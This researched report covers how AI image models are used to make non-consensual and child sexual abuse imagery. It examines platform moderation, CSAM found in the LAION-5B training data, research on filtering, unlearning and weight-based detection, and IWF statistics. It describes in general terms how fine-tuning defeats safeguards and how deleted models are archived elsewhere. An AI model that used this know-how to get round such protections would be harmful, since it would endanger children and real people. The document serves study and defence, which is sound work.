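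Hugging Face, the largest general host of AI models, had different rules with a similar gap. It started with almost no policy on models and wrote one in stages after a 2022 dispute over a chatbot trained on hateful posts from 4chan. Its 2023 rules restricted sexual content made without its subjects' explicit consent, as well as any content "published without the explicit consent of the people represented". Read broadly, the second rule would cover every unauthorised celebrity model. But when 404 Media examined the policy in 2025, it found nothing that explicitly prohibited models of real people.

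| | Civitai, mid-2023 to May 2025 | Civitai after May 2025 | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual pictures of real people | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited without explicit consent |
| Models of real people | Allowed, with modest pictures | Prohibited, whatever the rating | Not explicitly prohibited |
| Lawful adult content | Allowed | Allowed, except for some themes; on a second site since April 2026 | Not on the 2023 list of restricted content |
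| Sexual content involving minors | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, explain why hosts find models harder to moderate than pictures. A moderator can look at a picture and decide whether it breaks the rules. A model may contain content, because it can reproduce some of its training material, but it is also a tool people can use in ways its maker never intended.

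A host can therefore judge a model by its maker's intent, by how people have used it, or by what it could do. Intent is the easiest to check because the title and description often reveal it, but uploaders can lie. To learn how people use a model, a host would have to investigate what happens outside its own site. Judging by capability avoids both problems, but almost any capable image model could produce something abusive.

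Civitai's old rules relied on uploaders to mark models that represented a real person or a minor. A human moderator then reviewed new pictures made with those models. Gorwa and Veale point out that people making abusive material are unlikely to volunteer it for review.

The 2025 ban came closer to judging models by what they could do. Moderators no longer had to guess whether someone would use a model of an actress for pornography, because any model of her broke the rules. This closed the loophole for celebrities, but it also removed satire and harmless fan art. It helped private people less, since moderators can't easily tell whether an unfamiliar face belongs to a real person.

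Hugging Face has sometimes enforced its rules strictly. In 2023 it removed a model that imitated the singing voice of Xi Jinping, the Chinese leader, because a licence for the underlying software prohibited political uses. The company said the rights holder had asked for the removal. Gorwa and Veale worry that such licence terms could be used to suppress legitimate satire. Hugging Face said much less about the thousands of models re-uploaded from Civitai in 2025.

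### Where the removed models went

Civitai's users had begun saving models of real people well before the ban. When the site tightened its rules in 2023, one user reported spending an hour downloading every celebrity model they had liked. In May 2025, after Civitai announced its first concessions to payment processors, others organised a larger effort on Discord, which sped up once the site announced the full ban. Civitai let uploaders still reach their files for a short period, which was fair to people who had broken no rule but also gave the archivists more time.

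By July, volunteers had put more than 5,000 of these models on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. They gave the copies generic titles that did not reveal whom the models depicted. Hugging Face did not respond to repeated requests for comment or say whether it planned to moderate the models.

The reporters traced the copies using a list of deleted models from Wagner and Cetinic, who found that Civitai had removed at least 50,000 models of real people. The copies therefore amounted to at most about a tenth of the deleted models. More may have survived on other sites or on people's own computers. Still, two months after the ban, most of the deleted models had not turned up on the most obvious alternative host.

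In early 2026, Cui and colleagues studied a 4chan board and found more evidence that models survive deletion. Users there had posted links to 1,451 working models that their publishers described as NSFW, and 98.7% of these were on a single public archive. Nearly all the archived models had first appeared on Civitai or Hugging Face. The original host had deleted 63.0% of them, or roughly 900, at least once, but people could still download them.

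The finding shows that determined users can still get hundreds of deleted models, but not that 63% of all deleted models survive. Cui and colleagues started with working links on a forum where people trade sexual images, so they could not count models that had disappeared. People also have more reason to link to an archive when the original is gone, which would raise the percentage. Cui and colleagues conclude that hosts should concentrate on stopping harmful models before publication.

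Even removing all the models would do little to protect many of the people at risk. Of the 1,451 models, 864 were LoRAs of particular people, and when the researchers could identify the subject, it was almost always a female celebrity. But requests on the forum for pictures of non-celebrities outnumbered requests for celebrities by nearly three to one. Newer tools can make a sexual picture or video of someone from one photograph, without anyone first publishing a model of that person.

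### Friction and censorship

Kamachee and colleagues argue that hosts make the harm worse if they don't look for and remove models designed for NCII. They also think even imperfect obstacles help, and the re-uploads partly support this view. On Civitai, someone could find a model of an actress by typing her name and judge it by its sample pictures. The copies on Hugging Face had generic titles, which hid them from casual visitors as well as moderators. To find them, a visitor would first have to learn about the archive.

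404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that the ban would significantly hamper the making of non-consensual AI pornography "at least temporarily". That seems a fair guess, but no one has measured the amount of NCII before and after the ban. Tracking how many people downloaded copies of a fixed set of deleted models would show the ban's effect better than counting the copies.

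Critics of the card companies object mainly to how the decisions were made. Lawmakers have to pass a ban in public, and courts can strike it down. Civitai received its ultimatum in private, does not name the processors in its posts, and lost its card payments even after it had changed its rules. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* calls such companies the "ultimate arbiter" of what people can easily find online. It reports that pressure from payment processors also led Tensor.Art, another model-hosting platform, to restrict pornography and models of celebrities in July 2025.

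The same pressure affects adult creators who don't use AI, even when their work harms no identifiable person. Fansly, a subscription site, effectively banned furry content because payment processors classed some drawings of humanlike animals as simulated bestiality, according to 404 Media's *Massive Creator Platform Fansly Bans Furries*.

The objection is strong where the material is lawful and depicts consenting or fictional adults, but much weaker for models of real people who never agreed to them. Civitai had not banned those models in nearly two years of critical reporting, but the card companies helped bring about a ban within a few months. Pressure from private companies also did more than public criticism to close MrDeepFakes that same month. Whether such pressure is welcome depends heavily on what the companies target.

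A rule based on consent would prohibit less than either the processors' original demand or Civitai's ban. In May 2025, Civitai told users that it was working with industry partners on ways to verify consent, which might eventually allow some models of real people to return.

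## LAION-5B: keeping nudity and abuse material out of a model

Deleting an add-on from a platform doesn't change what the base model can draw. That depends mainly on the model's training pictures, so a developer who wants to prevent sexual images of children has to start with the training data. Stable Diffusion's training pictures came from LAION-5B, where a Stanford researcher found child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in 2023.

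### Links and captions

LAION-5B was a list of more than 5.85 billion entries with links to pictures on the public web. It contained no pictures itself, according to LAION (2023), the nonprofit that compiled it. LAION took the links from Common Crawl, a free index of the web, along with the descriptions that websites attach to pictures for people who cannot see them. A program discarded entries whose description clearly did not match the picture. Each remaining entry had the unsafe score that Stability AI later used to filter Stable Diffusion 2.

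Anyone who wanted to train a model downloaded the pictures from the original websites, and LAION could not recall those copies. As links went dead, later researchers could no longer see everything that earlier developers had downloaded.

LAION had tried to filter out illegal material with keywords and an image classifier. The Stanford researcher David Thiel called this a missed opportunity in the interview *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), because a child safety organisation could have helped LAION remove every known abuse image while it was compiling the list.

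### Thiel's search

Thiel, chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, began examining LAION-5B in September 2023, after someone outside Stanford reported suspicious pictures and got no response. Developers had been flagging some of the images in forums since April, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023). But nobody had counted them, partly because the law forbids searching for such images.

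Thiel therefore needed a way to find abuse images without viewing or downloading them. He submitted links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches a picture and compares its perceptual hash with those of known abuse images. The first sample produced no matches, but when he submitted the pictures with the highest unsafe scores, some matched. Staff at the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), who are legally allowed to view such material, checked the matches.

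Thiel used the confirmed images to search for others. LAION's data included a list of numbers representing each picture's content, and pictures of similar subjects have similar numbers. This search produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates for PhotoDNA. To find abuse images that no hotline had yet recorded, he ran unmatched pictures through a classifier from Thorn and sent the highest-scoring ones to C3P. NCMEC also gave him exact hashes of known files, which he compared with hashes in the dataset.

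PhotoDNA accepted only five links a second by default, so checking the whole dataset at that rate would have taken about 37 years. Thiel examined more than 32 million entries, or about half a percent of it, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). He found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, as 404 Media reported.

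The true number was probably higher, because about 30% of the links Thiel checked were already dead and he expected abuse images to disappear faster than other pictures. His "gut feeling" was that the dataset had contained two to five times as many abuse images as he found. The dataset also contained many intimate pictures that the people shown had probably never agreed to publish, and often nobody could tell whether they were adults.

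### Re-LAION-5B

LAION took the dataset offline on December 19, 2023, the day before Stanford published Thiel (2023), *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. LAION (2024) later complained that it had first heard of the findings from Bloomberg the day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. Earlier notice would have let LAION withdraw the links sooner but would not have removed the pictures from existing copies.

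Publishing a corrected list was risky because anyone could compare it with the old one and use the missing links to find abuse images. LAION therefore also removed tens of millions of other links, so that the illegal ones did not stand out.

LAION released a cleaned version of the dataset, Re-LAION-5B, on August 30, 2024, with 5.5 billion entries. The IWF and C3P had supplied 16.2 million hashes of suspected images and links, and Thiel supplied more. LAION found 2,236 matching links, including the 1,008 from Thiel's report, and removed them without opening any. One version also leaves out pictures that have both an unsafe score above 0.95 and suspicious words in their descriptions. A stricter version leaves out everything with a score above 0.45, which removes most adult content.

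LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on the number of links to suspected abuse material in the dataset, and says this refutes claims that there were many thousands. But the bound covers only images on its partners' lists. LAION matched exact hashes, which don't detect resized copies, and the lists don't include images that hotlines have never seen. Thiel's higher guess allowed for such images. LAION also points out that many of the 2,236 links were probably dead by 2024. Images can't be downloaded from dead links, but developers who trained models in 2022 may have downloaded them while the links still worked.

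Almost all the matches had unsafe scores above 0.99, so even the loose cut-off of 0.98 that Stability AI used for version 2.1 would have removed most of them. Version 1's developers trained it on pictures regardless of score.

### Combining two lawful subjects

Removing those 2,236 links would probably not have stopped version 1 from generating CSAM, because a model can combine subjects that appear only separately in its training images. Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, made this point about combining subjects when he defended version 2's filter. Version 1 was trained on ordinary pictures of children and on pictures of adults having sex, and Thiel blames that combination for its ability to produce abuse images. His count does not measure how much the abuse images in the training data added to that ability.

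Thorn and All Tech Is Human, another nonprofit, therefore recommend that developers remove images of children from any training set that includes adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta, Google and other companies have pledged to follow the two groups' recommendations.

Developers can also remove adult content from the training data but keep images of children, as Stability AI did for Stable Diffusion 2. A more drastic option is to remove all images of people. OpenAI researchers tried this with an early model and could not get it to draw anyone, but few users would want such a model.

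The choice matters more once users can fine-tune the model. If a developer removes adult content, someone who wants only lawful pictures of adults may train nudity back in, and the model can then combine it with what it learned from images of children. Demand for lawful pornography can thus undo a protection for children. If the developer removes images of children instead, people making adult content have little reason to add them back, though people who want abuse images still do.

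### A test with glasses

*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) tests how well it works to remove pictures of children. It first compares more than 20 ways of detecting children in two collections of web pictures. The best methods used both the picture and its caption. They found 93.9% of the pictures of children in one collection and 92.4% in the other, but they also flagged 35% and 13% of the pictures without children. If 7% of two billion pictures showed children, a filter that found 93.9% of them would miss about 8.5 million.

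Creţu and colleagues then trained small models with the same design as Stable Diffusion 1, some on the full collections and some on filtered ones. Since they could not lawfully test for CSAM, they tried to generate children wearing glasses. Glasses stood in for sexual content because, like nudity, they can change how recognisable a person is and whether viewers take them for a child. People then judged whether each picture matched the request.

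The researchers measured how many pictures a user must generate to have a 95% chance of at least one success. If each picture succeeds with probability r, this is the smallest n for which

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ ≥ 0.95

If one picture in four succeeds, for example, n is 11. With prompts alone, users of the filtered models needed 12 pictures for one collection and 9 for the other. A graphics processor makes a picture in seconds, so this delays them by a few minutes at most. After fine-tuning, the filtered models needed at most one picture more than the unfiltered ones. The filter made the children look seven to eight years older on average, but fine-tuning reduced this to about three years.

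The filter made no measurable difference when the researchers trained models to reproduce a particular child's face. That test involved only three children and five raters, so it could have missed a small effect.

A perfect filter might not have been enough either. To simulate one, the researchers used Stable Diffusion 1.4, which came out before the Pokémon character Sprigatito and so could not have learned about it. No prompt produced the character. After they fine-tuned the model, 87 of 100 pictures showed Sprigatito wearing glasses.

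Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering images of children out of training data gives limited protection to closed models and none to open ones. The conclusion about open models is fair for people willing to fine-tune, though the filter did slow down those who only wrote prompts. The researchers acknowledge that their exact numbers may not hold for CSAM, because they tested faces and clothed people. Larger models might need fewer attempts, since their training data would contain more images of children that the filter missed. The fine-tuning result is more likely to carry over, because it held even when the model had never seen the subject.

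The filter also removed innocent pictures, including so many of playgrounds in one collection that the model trained on it had trouble drawing them. Models trained on either filtered collection drew older women when asked for a "mother". A filter with fewer false alarms solved some of these problems but created others.

Kamachee and colleagues are more optimistic about filtering than Creţu and colleagues because they set a lower standard. Creţu and colleagues ask whether filtering stops a motivated offender, while Kamachee and colleagues ask whether it reduces the number of sexual images people make. Version 2 accounts for a tiny share of the sexual images on Civitai, which suggests that filtering can reduce that number.

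### How much training unlearning can withstand

To filter a finished model's training data, developers have to retrain the model from scratch, which Kale, Portnoff and colleagues call prohibitively expensive in *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*. Unlearning is much cheaper, but users can partly reverse most current methods with carefully chosen prompts or a little fine-tuning. Kamachee and colleagues describe one exception, a method from Abdalla and colleagues (2025) that resisted up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual images while still letting the model learn from harmless ones.

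Training records from Civitai show how 2,500 steps compares with common practice. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, found step counts for 349 NSFW add-ons made for Stable Diffusion XL. The median was 1,776, but a quarter of the add-ons took 4,000 steps or more. The method might therefore stop a typical hobbyist who followed the usual routine and gave up when it failed.

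Running 2,500 training steps would not delay a determined user for long. Creţu and colleagues ran 5,000 steps in 16 minutes on one graphics processor, so 2,500 would take about eight minutes at that speed, though the comparison is rough because the number of pictures per step can vary. They argue that removing a safeguard from an open model should take about as much work as training a new model, which takes far longer than a few minutes.

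Methods that resist fine-tuning usually need examples of the material they are meant to block, as Kale and colleagues point out, but developers cannot lawfully collect CSAM for this purpose. Unlearning is more useful on a hosted service, where users cannot retrain the model. Civitai uses a form of unlearning in its own generator.

### Auditing without making pictures

Companies usually test whether a model can do something dangerous by asking it to do it. In the United States, trying to generate CSAM is illegal whatever the purpose, even if the attempt fails. So without special legal permission, a developer cannot directly check whether a filter or unlearning has worked, and a platform cannot test a suspicious upload. "We had to throw out the entire toolkit," Suriyakumar said in a July 2026 MIT press release, published on WebWire as *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated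 content*.

The release describes a method called Gaussian probing, which Suriyakumar and colleagues at MIT, Boston University and Thorn had presented in a paper that April. The auditor attaches an add-on to its base model and feeds in random noise without a prompt. As the model denoises it, a program records values from inside the network but never decodes them into a picture. It then averages these values over T rounds of denoising and m samples of noise:

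Φ = (1 / mT) Σⱼ Σₜ H⁽ᵗ⁾(νⱼ)

Here νⱼ is one sample of noise and H⁽ᵗ⁾ is the set of internal values at round t. The result, Φ, summarises how the add-on has changed the model's behaviour. The researchers train a simple classifier on the summaries of add-ons whose purpose they already know, then use it to sort new ones.

The researchers tested the method on about 1,000 ordinary and adult add-ons from Civitai and on 126 that offenders had specialised for CSAM. Authorised organisations held the illegal add-ons throughout. The classifier caught all 126, but few were tested for each base model. The table's last column gives the highest miss rate consistent with a perfect score at 95% confidence.

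| Base model | CSAM add-ons tested | Caught | Ordinary add-ons wrongly flagged as CSAM | Possible miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 18 | Under 1% | Up to 15% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 34 | 34 | Under 1% | Up to 8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 74 | 4.2% | Up to 4% |

The "100 percent accuracy" in the press release applies only to the CSAM add-ons in this sample. Suriyakumar and colleagues warn against expecting near-perfect detection in practice. The classifier also flagged some adult add-ons as CSAM. The paper gives the rate for FLUX.1-dev as 1.9% in one place and suggests 2–4% for adult add-ons in another. Some of these flags may be correct, because the add-ons' makers could have used abuse images without saying so.

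Even a low rate of false alarms matters on a large platform. Suppose 100 of 100,000 uploads are CSAM add-ons, and the classifier catches them all but also flags 2% of the rest. It would flag about 2,100 files, of which only one in 21 would be illegal. Moderators could not settle doubtful cases by generating a picture, so they would have to rely on other evidence, such as the uploader's history.

The method is meant to detect add-ons trained directly on abuse images. It does not cover harmless add-ons that become dangerous in combination, and the researchers have not yet shown that it works on base models. Developers therefore cannot use it to determine whether a new model will combine children with nudity.

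In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published a simpler screen in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026). The researchers calculate the strongest change that an add-on makes to each of several layers and train a classifier on the results, without running the model. This takes little computing power and does not depend on uploaders' descriptions, which are often thin. Only 21% of 63,288 add-ons on one large platform came with detailed training records.

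Africa and colleagues tested their screen only on harmless add-ons. It scored 0.993 at distinguishing between those trained on faces of children, teenagers and adults, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It also made no confident mistakes on 627 add-ons about unrelated subjects, such as birds and textures. But a platform that relied on age alone would flag add-ons for ordinary family portraits, so the screen would also need to detect sexual content, and nobody has shown that it can detect the two together. The researchers also found two moderately effective ways to evade the screen, which they have not published.

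### What developers disclose

Outsiders usually cannot tell which of these protections a new open model has. Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports for ten popular open video models in 2025 and found few details of their safeguards. Only the report for Alibaba's Wan mentioned filtering sexual content from the training data, and it did so in a single sentence. None mentioned unlearning or tests of what the model could do after harmful fine-tuning. The licences for five of the ten models prohibited NCII.

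The researchers wrote to all ten developers and got one reply, from the makers of CogVideoX, who said they had filtered and tested their model but did not explain how. Other developers may also have filtered and tested their models without reporting it. Some may have said little because, as Kale and colleagues note, a detailed account of a model's safeguards can also show offenders which models are easiest to misuse.

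Developers who keep their training data secret also avoid the kind of scrutiny LAION received. Thiel suspects that other companies' models have similar problems, but he could search LAION-5B only because LAION had published it.

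## The Internet Watch Foundation's counts, 2023 to 2026

Nobody knows how many abuse images people make with open models, so researchers can't measure directly whether safeguards reduce the number. The best-known counts come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds CSAM online and works to get it removed. In March 2026 the IWF reported that AI-generated abuse imagery rose by 14% in 2025 and AI-generated abuse videos by 26,385%. Both figures are correct, but they cover only what analysts found and could identify as AI-made.

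### How analysts find and assess material

Members of the public report web pages to the IWF, and its analysts also search for material, which few other hotlines may legally do. The public supplied 78% of the confirmed AI reports over six months in 2024, according to the IWF's *Public exposure to ‘chilling’ AI child sexual abuse images and videos increases*. Analysts can search the open web and the dark web, which people reach with software that hides their identity. Their remit excludes peer-to-peer networks, encrypted chats and most pages behind a paywall, according to the IWF's *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023).

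One report usually means one web page, which may hold a single picture or hundreds. Analysts assess each item under UK law. If it looks like a photograph, the Protection of Children Act 1978 treats it like one, however someone made it. Cartoons, drawings and other unrealistic pictures count as "prohibited images" under a law from 2009. Realistic items also receive a severity category:

- Category A: penetrative sexual activity, sexual activity with an animal, or sadism.
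- Category B: non-penetrative sexual activity.
- Category C: other indecent images.

Analysts often find it harder to tell whether an item is AI-made than whether it is illegal. They record it as AI-generated only if its source or metadata indicates this. A polished, airbrushed look used to be another clue, but by 2025 many generated pictures were grainy and badly lit, like ordinary snapshots, according to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. Sometimes analysts recognise a picture as synthetic only because they know the child and know that the scene never happened. As generators improve, analysts will probably mistake more of their output for photographs, and the AI count will miss a growing share.

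### The main figures

| Period | Where analysts looked | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month in 2023 | One dark-web forum | Criminal AI images | 2,978 |
| March 9 to April 7, 2024 | One dark-web forum | Criminal AI images and videos | 3,512 |
| 2024 | Routine work | Realistic images and videos | 7,063 |
| 2025 | Routine work | Realistic images and videos | 8,029 |
| First half of 2026 | Routine work | Realistic still images only | 6,310 |

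The 2023 study covered 20,254 AI images that users had posted to the forum in a month. Analysts set aside 9,146 that showed no children or were clearly legal. Twelve analysts then spent 87.5 hours assessing the rest. They judged 2,562 to be realistic, criminal images and 416 to be prohibited images, which together made up about one in seven of the images posted.

The follow-up study in spring 2024 found 3,512 criminal items in 30 days, according to the IWF's *More AI-generated child sex abuse material is being posted online* (2024). Nine were deepfake videos, which had not appeared in the earlier study. Two one-month samples can't establish a trend, because a few prolific users could account for the difference.

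The IWF's annual figures exclude these forum studies, according to its *AI-generated child sexual abuse*. In its routine work in 2024, the IWF recorded 245 reports containing 7,644 AI items, including unrealistic ones. The forum study found almost half as many in a single month, so the annual totals omit a lot of material that IWF analysts have seen.

### Why one year produced such different percentages

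The growth between 2024 and 2025 depends almost entirely on which unit is counted. The still-image figure for 2024 and the number of items per report are calculated from the IWF's totals.

| Realistic AI material | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | +26,385% |
| Reports | 193 | 491 | +154% |
| Images and videos together | 7,063 | 8,029 | +14% |
| Still images | 7,050 | 4,586 | −35% |
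| Items per report | 37 | 16 | −55% |

Videos rose by 3,430 and still images fell by 2,464, so the combined total rose by 966. The IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) describes a "combined surge in still images and videos", although still images had fallen by about a third.

The percentage for videos is so high because the starting number was tiny:

(3,443 − 13) / 13 ≈ 263.85, or 26,385%

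The 13 also excludes the nine videos from the forum study. Adding them would lower the increase to about 15,550%. The rise is enormous either way, but the counts are a better measure of it than a percentage that nine videos can change so much.

Small differences between the IWF's releases don't affect these conclusions. The IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026) reported 3,440 videos in January, an increase of 26,362%. By March the count was 3,443, perhaps because analysts had finished assessing some late items. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives a two-year total of 15,036, which implies 7,007 items for 2024 instead of the earlier 7,063. The published 14% rise matches the earlier figure, and 7,007 would give 15%.

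*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) says the IWF reported 6,310 still images for the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 the IWF now gives for all of 2025. The IWF's earlier figure for 2025 was 4,586, which would make the increase 38%. At the same pace, the total for 2026 would be about 12,600 still images, nearly three times the 2025 total but only 1.8 times the 2024 total. The half-year figures do not cover videos, so they can't be used to tell whether the rise in videos continued.

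### Severity

Analysts placed 65% of the AI videos they found in 2025 in Category A, compared with 43% of other criminal videos. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) concludes that offenders use AI to make more extreme material. That is plausible, since a generated video can show acts that nobody filmed. But the AI videos may also have come from different kinds of sites than the others, and the comparison does not adjust for that.

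The share of videos in Category A also fell during the year. The IWF (2025) reported 1,286 AI videos in the first half, 1,006 of them (78%) in Category A. Subtracting these from the annual totals leaves 2,157 videos for the second half, about 57% of them in Category A. The number of Category A videos rose in the second half, but the number in less severe categories rose faster.

Among still images, AI images were more likely than others to be in Category A (23% against 15%), but also more likely to be in Category C (64% against 50%).

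### From found material to existing material

The number of AI items that analysts record depends on how many exist, how many of those the analysts see, and how many they recognise:

recorded = existing × share seen × share recognised as AI

The IWF acknowledges that its totals depend on where analysts look and what people report. A 14% rise could therefore mean that offenders made more material, analysts searched in better places, or the public reported more. Nobody knows what share of the material analysts see, or how much of that they recognise. For example, if they hypothetically saw 1% and recognised 80% of what they saw, the 8,029 items in 2025 would imply about a million in existence. If they saw 2%, the total would be about half a million.

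The counts give a minimum for what was online, and they show that AI imagery was still a small part of the IWF's work. It made up 1% of the 449,298 criminal images recorded in 2025 and appeared in about one in 640 of the 312,030 confirmed reports. The other 99% of images includes generated ones that were mistaken for photographs.

Evidence from outside the analysts' searches also points to growth. In the first half of 2026, Report Remove, a service that lets British children report sexual images of themselves, received 420 reports of images the children believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. The CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* notes that not all of these images were made with AI. At Stop It Now, a British helpline for people worried about their own behaviour, the number of callers who said they used AI to view or make abuse images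 doubled in a year. Greater awareness could explain part of either rise. The CyberTipline in the United States counts reports that companies file, so its totals can't be compared directly with the IWF's.

### Which models offenders prefer

The IWF calls open models "the tool of choice for offenders generating AI CSAM" because they run offline and without moderation. Offenders have praised particular models for being "uncensored", and threads about sharing models have attracted tens of thousands of views. In December 2025, analysts found 202 custom models on one forum, including some that generated likenesses of identified abuse victims or child celebrities.

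On some dark-web forums, users warn one another not to use hosted services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, because the operator might identify them. Some forums ban people who try. Open models lag several months behind the best hosted ones, so these users accept lower quality in return for privacy. Demand for sexual imagery doesn't fully explain their choice of open models, since they avoid even a hosted service with weak safeguards.

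This evidence comes from people who discuss their tools on hidden forums and are probably more skilled and cautious than most. Others may use hosted services and never mention it. In January 2026, analysts saw 16 images, three of them illegal, that a forum user claimed to have made with Grok Imagine, but they could not verify the claim. The IWF's reports show offenders adapting models that others had released and contain no evidence that developers changed a model to attract offenders.

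### The counts beside the release dates

| Open model and release date | What the IWF found afterwards |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | First AI abuse images in spring 2023 |
| Stable Video Diffusion, November 2023 | 13 videos in all of 2024 |
| Flux, August 2024 | Many more reports in late 2024, but fewer still images in 2025 |
| Tencent's HunyuanVideo, December 2024, and Alibaba's Wan, February 2025 | 1,286 videos in the first half of 2025 and about 2,157 in the second |

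The video figures match the models' release dates most closely. By the end of 2024, an open video model had been available for more than a year and the IWF had found very few videos, so availability alone was not enough to produce large numbers. The first fully synthetic abuse videos that analysts saw were jerky and unconvincing, and the numbers jumped after better models came out.

More searching alone is unlikely to explain the jump, because analysts should then have found more still images too. They believe some offenders switched from still images to video, which would account for both changes. But the IWF does not record such switches, and still images increased again in 2026. Analysts might also have found a few sites that specialised in video.

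The link between Flux and still images is much weaker. The IWF found AI abuse imagery on 42 web pages in the first half of 2024 and on between 150 and 200 in the second half, depending on whether the 42 included unrealistic pictures. Flux came out early in the second half, but if it had caused a lasting rise in output, still images should not have fallen by a third the next year.

Hosted video generators such as OpenAI's Sora were improving at about the same time as the open ones, so the dates alone can't show how much each contributed to the rise. The IWF says only that open video models "may also have contributed". Together with the forum users' stated preferences, the timing makes open models a likely cause, but nobody has measured how much of the rise they account for. Monthly counts of videos by model would be a much better test. These could draw on the metadata in some files that names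 the software used, although offenders can remove it.

### Children whose images offenders reuse

Many of these images involve real children. The IWF describes a woman it calls Olivia, now in her 20s, whose abuser took pictures of her when she was between three and eight. Offenders have used those pictures to train add-ons that anyone can download for free, so new images of her can appear long after the abuse ended. One person had shared models of 128 victims by 2024.

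In a 2017 survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, nearly 70% of survivors said they lived in constant fear that someone who had seen images of their abuse would recognise them, and 30% said this had happened. The survey predates image generators, but generated images of the same victims could plausibly add to that fear.

Offenders also alter ordinary photographs of children who have never been abused. Girls have told the IWF that extortionists used AI to make them appear naked, and that they were terrified their parents or friends would see the pictures. In 2025, girls appeared in 97% of the AI images in which analysts recorded the child's sex. Generated material can delay the rescue of other children, because police may search for a child who does not exist or dismiss a real one as synthetic.

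Some people argue that wholly synthetic images could give offenders a safer substitute for photographs of abuse. The IWF replies that there is no evidence for this and that viewing such material may lead to contact with children. It cites a Finnish survey of people who had viewed CSAM, in which 44% said it had made them think about seeking contact with a child and 37% said they had sought it. The survey can't show that generated images cause abuse, because it wasn't specifically about AI images and because people who already wanted contact may be more likely to view CSAM. Among Stop It Now callers who had accessed AI images, 91% had also seen images of real children, so for those callers AI images had not been a complete substitute. Children such as Olivia are harmed whether or not synthetic images act as a substitute for other offenders.

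### The IWF's requests and the objections

In 2023 the IWF asked for regulators to oversee models, including open ones, before release, and for search engines to stop listing models linked to CSAM. It now wants UK law to require developers to test their models and build in safeguards before release. The British government has proposed a legal defence for approved bodies and developers that test whether models can make abuse images, but testing would remain voluntary. It has also outlawed models adapted to make such images. On wider regulation, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that "nothing is off the table" but that he would ask whether a law made people safer.

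In a poll of 2,204 British adults that the IWF published in March 2026, 78% agreed that companies should have to test for harms before release. But Creţu and colleagues' fine-tuning results suggest that an open base model could pass such a test and still become dangerous once someone adapts it. The IWF wants audits to continue after release, but these would not affect copies people already have. Pre-release testing could still catch models that make abuse images without any adaptation. A ban on any open model that users could adapt for abuse might rule out almost every capable one, including for lawful uses.

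In the European Union, the IWF has campaigned to criminalise AI abuse material in all its forms. Member states' governments proposed an exemption for "personal use", which the IWF considers a loophole. A US district court has also ruled that the Constitution may protect purely private possession. The case for an exemption is strongest for wholly fictional images, but even trained analysts often can't tell whether an image draws on a real child. EU negotiators reached a political agreement on the new directive in 2026, and the IWF urged member states to put it into national law quickly.

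The IWF also wants a permanent legal basis in the EU for companies to detect and delete abuse material, according to BRF Nachrichten's *Immer mehr KI-Bilder von Kindesmissbrauch im Netz*. Privacy campaigners have long objected to scanning private messages because it exposes everyone's correspondence to search.

Tougher criminal laws can also affect children who make or share these images. The Youth Justice Legal Centre, in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), warns of new legal risks for them as generated and photographed material become harder to tell apart. In a 2023 case in Spain, 20 girls came forward as victims of nudification apps, and investigators identified 11 boys who had helped make or circulate the pictures. In South Korea, teenagers made up more than 80% of those arrested after a wave of sexual deepfakes in 2024.

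## Amazon's reports and the limits of hash matching

The US count of child abuse cases involving AI has grown far faster than the IWF's. US companies must report suspected CSAM on their services to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs. Reports linked to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. For 2025, NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (March 2026) gives more than 1.5 million, but its later page *Generative AI (GAI)* gives "more than 400,000".

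Amazon accounts for nearly all of the difference. It sent about 1.1 million reports in 2025, then withdrew almost all of them because the files were not CSAM.

### What Amazon reported

Amazon trains its AI models partly on material from the public web. Before training, it compares this material with hashes of known abuse images, removes any files that match and reports them to NCMEC. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, so a company can search for an abuse image without keeping a copy.

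The public first heard of these reports in July 2025, when The New York Times wrote that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, 380,000 of them from Amazon. The article described the reports as a flood of AI-generated images, and a press release for a Senate bill repeated the claim. In January 2026 Bloomberg reported that Amazon had been scanning training data and that none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material.

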